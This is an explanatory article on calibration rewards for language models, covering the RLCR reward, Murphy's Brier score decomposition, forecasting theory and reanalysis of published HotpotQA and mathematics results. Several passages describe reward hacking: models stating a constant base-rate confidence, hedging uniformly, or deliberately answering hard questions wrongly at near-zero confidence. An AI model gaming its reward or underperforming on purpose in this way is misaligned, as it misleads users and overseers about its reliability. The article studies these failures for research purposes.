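# Uninformative confidence under calibration rewards for language models

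## What is a calibration reward, and what does it ask of a model?

A calibration reward is a training reward that depends on the confidence a language model states in its answer and on whether the answer is correct. Developers use such rewards to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. If a model gives 70% confidence to a hundred answers and about seventy of them are correct, its confidence is calibrated at that level. Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, close to its average success rate, a user cannot use that number to tell right answers from wrong ones.

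The model receives a question, writes some reasoning, gives an answer, and then states its confidence that the answer is correct as a number c between 0 and 1. A grader checks the answer and returns a correctness label z, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The grader depends on the task. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, whose reward most later work uses as a comparison, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) graded factual questions by exact string match and mathematics with a program that checks whether two expressions are equal. For trivia, they asked a second language model for a yes or a no. Each of these graders can make mistakes.

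Other ways to get a model's confidence include reading the probabilities it assigned to its own words and asking the same question many times to see how often the answers agree. A number written as text needs only one response and no access to the model's internals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists two uses for it: selective prediction, where a system keeps only the answers above some confidence, and routing, where a system uses the confidence to choose which model should handle a question. Both depend on wrong answers getting lower numbers than right ones.

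### Training on groups of answers

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper and 32 in the work of Damani and colleagues, and each answer gets a reward R. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from R and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Because the advantage is relative to the group, the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers earn the same reward. As Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, all the words in an answer also share one advantage,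 so training makes the reasoning, the final answer and the confidence number more or less likely together.

The usual reward for training reasoning models is just z, the correctness of the answer. Suppose a model writes four answers to one question. Two are right, with stated confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with 0.3 and 0.9. Both right answers earn 1 and both wrong ones earn 0, whatever their stated confidence. So once the reasoning and the answer are fixed, the update on average favours no confidence number over any other. The stated confidence can still drift, because training changes the same network that writes it, but the reward doesn't push it towards the model's actual chance of being right.

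This reward also favours guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on correctness alone, and afterwards almost all of its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1.

### Four ways to score a confidence

Researchers use four standard measures, which one example can illustrate. A model answers ten questions. It gives a confidence of 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, one of which is right. Its base rate, the share of all its answers that are correct, is 0.5.

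**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. In the example, the bin at 0.8 has no gap and the bin at 0.4 has a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.1. A lower ECE is better. Damani and colleagues used ten bins.

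**The Brier score** skips the bins and takes the squared difference between confidence and label, answer by answer:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σ (c − z)²

A right answer at 0.8 confidence scores 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.64. The average over the ten answers is 0.18, and lower is again better.

**The logarithmic score** is harsher on confident mistakes:

Log score = −(1 / N) · Σ [z · ln c + (1 − z) · ln(1 − c)]

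Only the first term counts for a right answer, and only the second for a wrong one. The ten answers average 0.55. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.6 at confidence 0.8, 4.6 at 0.99, and infinite at exactly 1, so anyone who trains on this score has to cap it.

**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is about order only. Take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

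AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · ties) / all pairs

The example has 25 such pairs. Sixteen are in the right order, eight are ties and one is in the wrong order, which gives 20 / 25 = 0.8. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the example leaves it at 0.8 but makes the ECE much worse.

### Why the true chance is the best number to state

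A training reward must not give the model a better score for stating a confidence other than its actual chance of being right, though an evaluation measure can do without this property. A score that has it is called a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one example.

Let p be the true chance that the answer is correct. With probability p the label is 1 and the loss is (c − 1)². With probability 1 − p the label is 0 and the loss is c². The expected loss is therefore

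p(c − 1)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last step completes the square. The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the confidence c. The first term is zero when c = p and positive everywhere else, so p is the single best confidence to state. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the same identity with the sign reversed, for a reward with expected value 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

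A score can easily fail this test. One example is the plain distance |c − z|, used in place of its square. With p = 0.7, a model that states 0.7 loses 0.42 on average, while a model that states 1.0 loses only 0.30. Training on that score would teach a model to overstate its confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong. ECE is also improper, but for a different reason. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of calibration in neural networks that predict the activity of molecules, describes calibration errors as scores that measure only calibration.

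The logarithmic score is proper as well. Its expected value, written as a reward, is p · ln c + (1 − p) · ln(1 − c). The slope is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) built the reward in *Rewarding Doubt* on this score. Their models stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and they clipped the extremes at 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the logarithm finite. They had the model write its answer first, then froze the answer and trained only the confidence, so the model could not improve its score by changing its answers.

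The derivation treats p as the true chance that an answer is correct, but once a model has written "Paris", the answer is either right or wrong, so that chance is 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues raise this in a footnote and reply that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. In practice, p can be read as the success rate over all the cases that look the same to the model when it writes its confidence. If the model can detect some sign that one derivation is less reliable than another, the two have different values of p, and the best policy gives them different confidence. If it can detect no such sign, the best it can do is give every answer the same confidence. The proof holds in both cases and does not show which one applies to a given model.

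### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward for one answer is

R = z − (c − z)²

The first term is the ordinary correctness reward, which encourages the model to answer correctly. The second is the negative Brier loss, which encourages the model to state a confidence that matches its chance of being right. Here is how the second term treats the four answers from before, alongside the correctness reward. Each advantage is the reward minus the group mean. Damani and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation because they thought leaving this out might help the model learn from badly miscalibrated examples.

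| Confidence c | Label z | Reward z | Advantage | RLCR reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.84 | +0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.04 |

The confident wrong answer now gets more than three times the penalty of the doubtful one. But the doubtful answer still has a negative advantage, and all its words share that advantage, so the update also makes the sensible 0.3 a little less likely. The model learns about confidence only from the difference between answers, over many samples.

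The correctness term also keeps a model from earning full reward for wrong answers given with confidence 0. With the Brier term alone, a model that states its true chance p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. This is lowest at p = 0.5 and highest, at zero, when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong, so a model can score perfectly by writing nonsense with confidence 0. Damani and colleagues used only the Brier term to train a model that could already answer the questions, and the model collapsed to empty or trivial answers at confidence 0.

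Adding z changes the expected reward to p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so a better answer always has a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this result for bounded proper scores. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so no fixed bonus for correctness can outweigh it everywhere. For the Brier score, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the guarantee holds only if the weight on the Brier term is no larger than the weight on correctness.

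RLCR uses equal weights, which puts it exactly at that limit, and the expected reward for an honest attempt, p², is small when p is small. On a question the model gets right one time in ten, an honest attempt scores 0.01 on average, against 0 for a deliberate failure at confidence 0. The reward therefore favors trying, but only slightly on hard questions.

In theory, a model earns the most reward by giving the best answer it can find and its best estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Training may not reach this optimum, and a model can collect much of the available reward, or a good calibration figure, in easier ways. It can state its base rate as its confidence in every answer. In the ten-answer example, that means writing 0.5 ten times, which lowers the ECE from 0.1 to zero. It can hedge equally on easy and hard questions, with the same middling number or the same cautious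 wording. Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn that a model which always gives moderate confidence could look well calibrated under ECE. A model can also give up on hard questions, either by declining them or by deliberately answering wrongly with a confidence near zero, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking.

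## Why is calibrated confidence useless if it never varies?

Suppose three language models give the same 100 answers, 60 of them correct, but state different confidence in them. Model A states 0.6 every time. Model B states 0.9 on 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which 15 are correct. Model C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but states 1.0 for the better group and 0.6 for the worse one.

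| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 always | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 1.0 or 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

By ECE, A and B are equally good and C is the worst. But C is more useful than A for deciding which answers to trust, because 70% of the answers to which C gives its lower confidence are wrong, while A gives every answer the same confidence. The Brier score does rank A last, and the reason is in its algebra.

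### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Murphy published the standard split of the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), a paper on weather forecasting. Applied to a language model, the split groups answers by the confidence the model stated. Group k has n_k answers, all with confidence c_k, and a share a_k of them is correct. N is the total number of answers, and ā is the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct.

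Every answer in a group has the same confidence, so completing the square works as it does for a single answer, with a_k in place of the true chance p:

mean of (c_k − z)² in group k = (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k)

Averaging over the groups, with each group weighted by its size, gives

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) a_k(1 − a_k)

The first sum is the miscalibration. The second is the doubt that remains once a user knows which group an answer belongs to. It splits again, because the average of a_k² equals ā² plus the variance of a_k around ā:

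Σ (n_k / N) a_k(1 − a_k) = ā(1 − ā) − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − ā)²

Putting the pieces together:

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − ā)², the variance of the success rate across groups, and uncertainty is ā(1 − ā). Resolution is subtracted, so increasing it improves the score.

If a model states the same confidence for every answer, all its answers fall into one group. That group's success rate is the base rate, so the resolution is (ā − ā)² = 0 whatever the stated confidence is. If the stated confidence equals the base rate, the miscalibration is also zero. The Brier score then equals the uncertainty term, which for model A is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

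| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same three terms more directly by comparing the Brier scores of three forecasts: the issued forecast, a recalibrated version that replaces each number with the success rate of its group, and a constant equal to the base rate. If C is the issued forecast, B is the recalibrated version and A is the constant. Miscalibration is C's score minus B's, 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, and resolution is A's score minus B's, 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09.

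Anyone with enough graded answers can therefore repair C by reading 1.0 as 0.9 and 0.6 as 0.3. Relabelling doesn't help with A, because it can only turn one constant into another. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that, in general, recalibration can remove miscalibration but cannot restore a distinction that was lost in the stated number.

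Bröcker proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score, not just squared error, splits in the same way and that a better-informed forecaster gains on the resolution term. Under the logarithmic score, A's penalty is 0.67 and B's is 0.47. C's penalty is infinite because it gave 1.0 to five wrong answers, but relabelling lowers it to 0.47, the same as B's.

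The uncertainty term makes it hard to compare the Brier scores of models with different accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than B, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Resolution is also hard to measure in small samples. If a model states a different number for each of 100 answers, each group holds one answer and has a success rate of 0 or 1, so the measured resolution is 0.24, the maximum, even if the model picked the numbers at random. Researchers usually put such numbers into bins, but Siegert notes that the three terms may then no longer add up to the original Brier score.

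Real image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019) took a network that labels 78.3% of its test images correctly and grouped the images by several measures of its uncertainty. They used each group's past success rate as the confidence. When they grouped images by the network's own top probability, the best group was right 99.5% of the time and the worst 21.1%. With 20 groups, the ECE was about 0.01 for all four measures they compared, while the Brier score ranged from 0.115 to 0.168. Stating 0.783 for every image would score about 0.170, so the weakest measure was almost as uninformative as a constant, even though its ECE was about the same as the others'.

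In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) paired photographs of faces with an invented disease whose risk depended on age, so they knew each true probability and could check such measures against it. Across the methods they compared, the Brier score closely followed the error against the true probabilities, but ECE, two other calibration measures and a ranking measure did not.

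A calibration reward built on the Brier score therefore rewards B more than A. But a model can achieve much of the possible improvement without any information about individual answers. An overconfident model that states a confidence of 1.0 on all 100 answers has a Brier score of 0.40. Switching to a constant 0.6 lowers the score by 0.16, and learning B's distinction lowers it by another 0.09, so the constant alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement.

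### What the confidence is worth to a user

Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a right answer, loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring an answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average gain from acting is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

With model A, every answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, so acting on any of them loses 1 on average. The user does best by ignoring all 100, for a total of 0. With model B, the user acts on the 50 answers with 0.9 confidence, gaining 45 from the right ones and losing 20 on the five wrong ones, for a total of 25. Someone who knew which answers were right would gain 60.

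C also yields 25 for this user, because its two numbers happen to fall on the correct sides of 0.8, but its miscalibration matters at other stakes. If a wrong answer loses only 1, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. A user who trusts C's numbers then acts on both groups, gaining 40 on the first and losing 20 on the second, for a total of 20, half of what B yields. Relabelling C raises the total to 40.

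A also yields 20 at these milder stakes, since acting on every answer is now worthwhile. So a user can learn from a constant base rate whether the model is worth using at all for a given purpose, but a single line in the model's documentation would give them the same information.

### Variation by dataset, by question and by answer

B's resolution could come only from recognising the kind of question. Suppose the 50 answers at 0.9 are all to trivia questions and the 50 at 0.3 are all to competition mathematics questions. A user who asks only mathematics questions then sees 0.3 every time, which is as uninformative as A's 0.6.

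To separate the levels, suppose the 100 answers are ten attempts at each of ten questions, five trivia and five mathematics. The model always gets four of the trivia questions right and gets the fifth right half the time. It gets each of three mathematics questions right half the time and never solves the other two. That makes 45 correct trivia answers and 15 correct mathematics answers, as before. The table gives the best calibrated confidence at each level of detail, with the total for the user who loses 4 on a wrong answer.

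| Confidence varies by | Values stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dataset | 0.9, 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 25 |
| Question | 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 40 |
| Individual answer | 1.0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 60 |

All four rows are perfectly calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a chain rule for nested levels of information that explains the drops in the Brier score. Each drop equals the variance of the finer success rates around the coarser ones: 0.09 for knowing the dataset, 0.05 for knowing the question and 0.10 for knowing which attempt went wrong.

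The level at which confidence needs to vary depends on its use. Routing requires confidence that varies between questions. Choosing among several sampled answers requires confidence that varies between answers to the same question, so question-level confidence doesn't help. The last row is a limit that no real model should be expected to reach, since the model would have to spot every one of its own mistakes. Designers of calibration rewards have to decide which of these levels a reward should act on.

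Ordinary chat models may not even match their confidence to their average accuracy on each question set. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested 11 models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 to GPT-4o, on ten question sets with 17 different prompts. Average accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the question set, but stated confidence stayed high. Most models put nearly all their confidences close together, so resolution was generally low. For the smallest model, accuracy was about the same whatever confidence it stated.

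### What forecasters already knew

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a forecaster whose forecast every day is the long-run frequency of rain. This person is well calibrated, but "clearly useless as a forecaster" to anyone who already knows that frequency.

They compare calibrated forecasters by what they call refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could produce the second one's forecasts from the first one's, possibly using a random draw but no further information about the weather. A listener can turn B's forecasts into A's by replacing both numbers with 0.6. Nobody can turn A's forecasts into B's, because A's 0.6 doesn't show which group an answer belonged to. The constant forecaster is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters, and one who always says 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined.

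DeGroot and Fienberg apply a theorem on convex functions that explains why refinement matters to users. If one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another, the average of any continuous convex function of the stated probability is at least as high for the first. The payoff of the user above, 5p − 4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, is such a function. So a user of this kind does at least as well on average with the more refined forecaster, whatever the stakes.

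Some pairs of models have no such ranking. Suppose model D states 1.0 on 20 answers, all correct, and 0.5 on the other 80, of which 40 are correct. A user who loses 4 on a wrong answer gains 20 with D and 25 with B. For a user who loses 19 on a wrong answer, acting is worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.95, so B yields nothing and D still yields 20. B has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.20, but that score averages over many possible stakes, so the second user would be right to ignore it.

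Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned the idea into a rule that forecasts of quantities such as wind speed should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. It depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes.

One simulation tested the usual calibration check over 10,000 rounds. Each round drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and gave the distribution the outcome was drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always gave a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the correct overall spread of outcomes. The check looks at where each outcome falls within its forecast, and both forecasters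 passed it. So did two others whose forecasts had built-in errors. The ideal forecasts were sharper than the climatological ones, with a central 90% range about 3.3 units wide compared with about 4.7.

When a model states its confidence in each answer, the counterpart of sharpness is the spread of those confidences across answers. Spread equals resolution only when the confidences are calibrated. Random confidences between 0 and 1 have a wide spread but no resolution, which is why the rule puts calibration first.

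A forecaster can come close to calibration without knowing any meteorology. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is badly wrong. But if the forecaster may choose forecasts partly at random, a method based on the record of past days comes close to calibration in the long run, whatever the weather.

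This result goes further than the constant base rate, which is calibrated only if the forecaster knows the right frequency. Foster and Hart (2023) say that it casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. In their example, rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 50%, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The method behind the result needs to see outcomes as it goes along, which a language model answering users usually does not. The result is still a warning about evaluation, because a system with no knowledge of its own mistakes can achieve a low calibration error.

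### When the base rate is the honest number

However, if model A has no information about which of its 100 answers are more likely to be correct, 0.6 is the best confidence it can state for each, and stating 0.9 for some and 0.3 for others would be guesswork.

Confidence that never varies can be calibrated and still useless. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, make a similar point about ice hockey. Home teams won 53% of National Hockey League games in the 2020–21 season, so predicting 0.53 for every game is calibrated but gives nobody a reason to act. But a forecaster who cannot tell likely winners from likely losers cannot vary the predictions and stay calibrated. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, therefore state the goal as sharpness, subject to calibration, "on the basis of the available information set".

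A constant confidence is a reporting failure only if the model has information about its mistakes that its stated confidence leaves out. If the model lacks that information, rewarding its stated confidence can't elicit it.

To tell the two apart, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado first use held-out answers to estimate the actual success rate for each confidence level the model states. They then train a predictor of correctness on more detailed inputs and take the average squared difference between its predictions and those success rates. If the predictor could sort model A's answers into groups that are right 90% and 30% of the time, this average would be 0.09, all of it reflecting information that A's confidence leaves out. If it could do no better than predicting 0.6 for every answer, there would be no evidence that anything is missing.

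If a predictor can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, what that shows depends on the predictor's inputs. A predictor that sees how other models did on the same question may use information that the model never had. To show that the model itself holds the information, the predictor should work from the model's internal activations or from how often its repeated answers to a question agree. It should also be tested within a single dataset, or preferably among answers to a single question, because otherwise it may only have learned that mathematics is harder than trivia. A predictor's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the predictor may be too simple to find the information. Even if it succeeds, the information in the activations may not be in a form that the model can use when it states its confidence.

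Changing the prompt avoids that last problem because the model still writes the confidence itself. Yang and colleagues compared a plain request for a percentage with a longer prompt that asked for the probability of being correct, described sources of uncertainty and included five examples with hand-picked confidences. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's confidences clearly differed between right and wrong answers, but resolution across all the models together rose only marginally. The examples were about other questions, so they probably gave the models little information about which new answers would be wrong. The models must have had some of that information under the plain prompt too. However, they answered the questions afresh under each prompt, so their answers may have changed along with their confidence.

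## How can one tell whether a calibration gain carries information?

Anyone with a model's graded answers can decompose its Brier score to find the resolution. Published papers often report only the accuracy, Brier score, ECE and AUROC, rounded to two decimals, but these are enough for a rough test.

Start with p(1 − p), the Brier score of a constant at the base rate, where p is now the model's accuracy on the dataset. Rearranging Murphy's split of the Brier score gives

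p(1 − p) − Brier = resolution − miscalibration

Miscalibration can't be negative, so a Brier score below p(1 − p) means that resolution is above zero and the confidence carries some information. The difference between p(1 − p) and the Brier score doesn't depend on how anyone groups the answers, so it avoids the trouble with measuring resolution in small samples.

A Brier score above p(1 − p) can mean that the confidence carries no information, or that it carries some but is so miscalibrated that a constant confidence of p still scores better. AUROC helps to separate the two cases. If it is well above 0.5, recalibrating the confidence on held-out answers can improve the Brier score. If it is close to 0.5, the confidence usually carries little information.

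### RLCR on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two different paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but in two thirds of the training questions, one or both of the necessary paragraphs were missing. The main test used 1,000 questions with both necessary paragraphs present.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Constant, p(1 − p) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
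|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.233 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.233 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.233 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.233 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The first four rows show ratings of the same answers, which come from the model trained on correctness alone. The probe is a simple classifier on that model's final-layer activations. The separate classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict correctness from the question and the written solution.

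RLCR lowers the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. A constant confidence of 0.621 would lower it to 0.235, so about 84% of the drop requires no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the published scores are rounded, the true share could be from 81% to 87%.

The remaining gain of 0.025 in Brier score reflects information in the confidence. RLCR's 95% intervals are 0.20 to 0.22 for Brier score and 59% to 65% for accuracy. Over that range of accuracy the constant scores between 0.227 and 0.242, so the gain is small but probably not an accident of the test questions. The AUROC of 0.69 also suggests that the confidence is informative. The 95% intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

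The probe has an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.37 for the same model's stated confidence, but its Brier score is no better than that of a constant prediction. Almost all of its improvement comes from lowering the average confidence.

The probability the model assigns to the words of its answer has the best AUROC in the table and nearly the worst Brier score. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on its answer while reasoning, so the words of the answer then have a probability close to 1. The small differences between these probabilities still rank the answers well. So a model trained without a calibration reward had some information about its errors, even though its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50.

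RLCR does better on questions like those it trained on. On 500 held-out questions with paragraphs missing, its accuracy was 44.4%, so a constant confidence of 44.4% would give a Brier score of 0.247. RLCR's Brier score was 0.19, with an AUROC of 0.80. Part of this improvement is probably easy to learn, because the model can notice when the paragraphs don't contain the answer.

Other versions of the experiment had less success on the main test:

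| Version | Accuracy | Constant | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 61.3% | 0.237 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR on Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 0.236 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward on the confidence part only | 62.0% | 0.236 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| RLCR, told to skip its analysis of uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.236 | 0.23 | not given |

All four are better calibrated than models trained on correctness alone, which had Brier scores of 0.36 to 0.38 on this test, but none clearly beats a constant. The last row is the original RLCR model with a different prompt. Normally it writes a passage about what might be wrong with its answer before it states a number. Without that passage, its responses are less than half as long and most of its advantage over the constant disappears.

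### Mathematics and unfamiliar datasets

When results are averaged over several datasets, a constant's Brier score, p(1 − p), has to be worked out separately for each dataset, because it is much smaller when accuracy is high. Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems, and averaged the results over three test sets. RLCR's average accuracy was 72.7%, for which p(1 − p) is 0.199, and its average Brier score was 0.17. The difference of 0.03 is therefore not a reliable measure of the gain over a constant.

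| Test set | Constant | RLCR | Constant | RLCR with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.240 | 0.23 | 0.247 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 0.093 | 0.10 | 0.087 | 0.08 |
| Big-Math | 0.215 | 0.18 | 0.208 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.183 | 0.17 | 0.181 | 0.14 |

Compared with a constant, the gain shrinks to about 0.013, and nearly all of it comes from Big-Math, the source of the training problems. The correctness-only model averaged 0.28, so a constant accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement.

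The warm-up made a larger difference. The RLCR model's comments on its own mathematics were generic, so the researchers had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write step-by-step critiques of 500 solutions. They fine-tuned the small model on these critiques, which contained no confidence scores, before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat the constant by 0.04 on average, and its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 without the warm-up.

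A constant confidence equal to the base rate is an unfair baseline on a dataset the model has never seen, because the model has no information about its accuracy p there. If it states a constant c, its Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). With c = 0.5 this is 0.25 for every p, so any model can reach 0.25 without any information about its accuracy.

The table shows the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model on six datasets that it did not train on.

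| Dataset | Accuracy | Constant at that accuracy | RLCR Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.106 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.238 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.079 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.243 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
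| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.118 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.172 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's average Brier score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 of a model that always states 0.5. It is also better than the 0.246 from the best single constant for all six datasets, which is their average accuracy, 0.562. But it is worse than the average score from a separate constant for each dataset, which RLCR clearly beats only on TriviaQA. A user could set each constant by estimating a dataset's accuracy p from 50 graded answers, which would add p(1 − p)/50, or at most 0.005, to the expected Brier score.

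The AUROC results are more encouraging. AUROC is above 0.7 on four of the six datasets, so recalibrating RLCR's confidence with the same graded answers would probably beat a constant on those four.

CommonsenseQA shows why the test needs both steps. The correctness-only model stated almost complete certainty on every question and happened to be right 90.8% of the time, so its Brier score and ECE were both 0.09. RLCR scored worse on both, at 0.17 and 0.30, but its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only model. Damani and colleagues call the correctness-only model's calibration on this dataset a spurious correlation.

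The RLCR model trained on mathematics did not generalize as well. On five datasets outside mathematics, its average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 0.5 every time. It was still much better than the correctness-only baseline, which scored 0.49.

### What ECE and AUROC miss

ECE does not measure resolution, and it also depends on where the bins begin and end. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, give an example with four answers, two right and two wrong. One model states 0.7 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. The other states 0.9 for each right answer, 0.99 for one wrong answer and 0.01 for the other. They score both models at 0.30 because they measure the distance between confidence and label answer by answer, without bins. With ten equal-width bins, the first model's ECE is still 0.30. The second model's is 0.30 if 0.9 falls in the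 bin below and 0.20 if it falls in the bin above. Under the second convention, the model that was 99% sure of a wrong answer gets the better score.

Random confidences can have a lower ECE than the ones a model states. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label texts from four datasets and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidences had an average ECE of 0.235, and random ones had 0.223. The AUROC was 0.66 for the stated confidences and 0.48 for the random ones.

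AUROC ignores the size of the confidence values, and it can also be the same for quite different models when many answers share a value. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives a confidence of 0.2 to ten of its wrong answers and 0.67 to the other 90 answers. Its AUROC is 0.63. Another model could reach 0.63 with a weak signal spread over every answer. A user who wants to throw out the ten worst answers should prefer the first model, but its confidence doesn't help separate right from wrong among the other 90. AUROC also rises if a model fails hard questions on purpose and gives those answers a confidence near zero.

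### Curves for dropping doubtful answers

Measures of selective prediction track how the error rate changes as a user drops the least confident answers. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the remaining answers (the risk) against the share of answers that remain (the coverage). An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share dropped, so it contains the same information. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, where smaller is better for risk and larger is better for accuracy.

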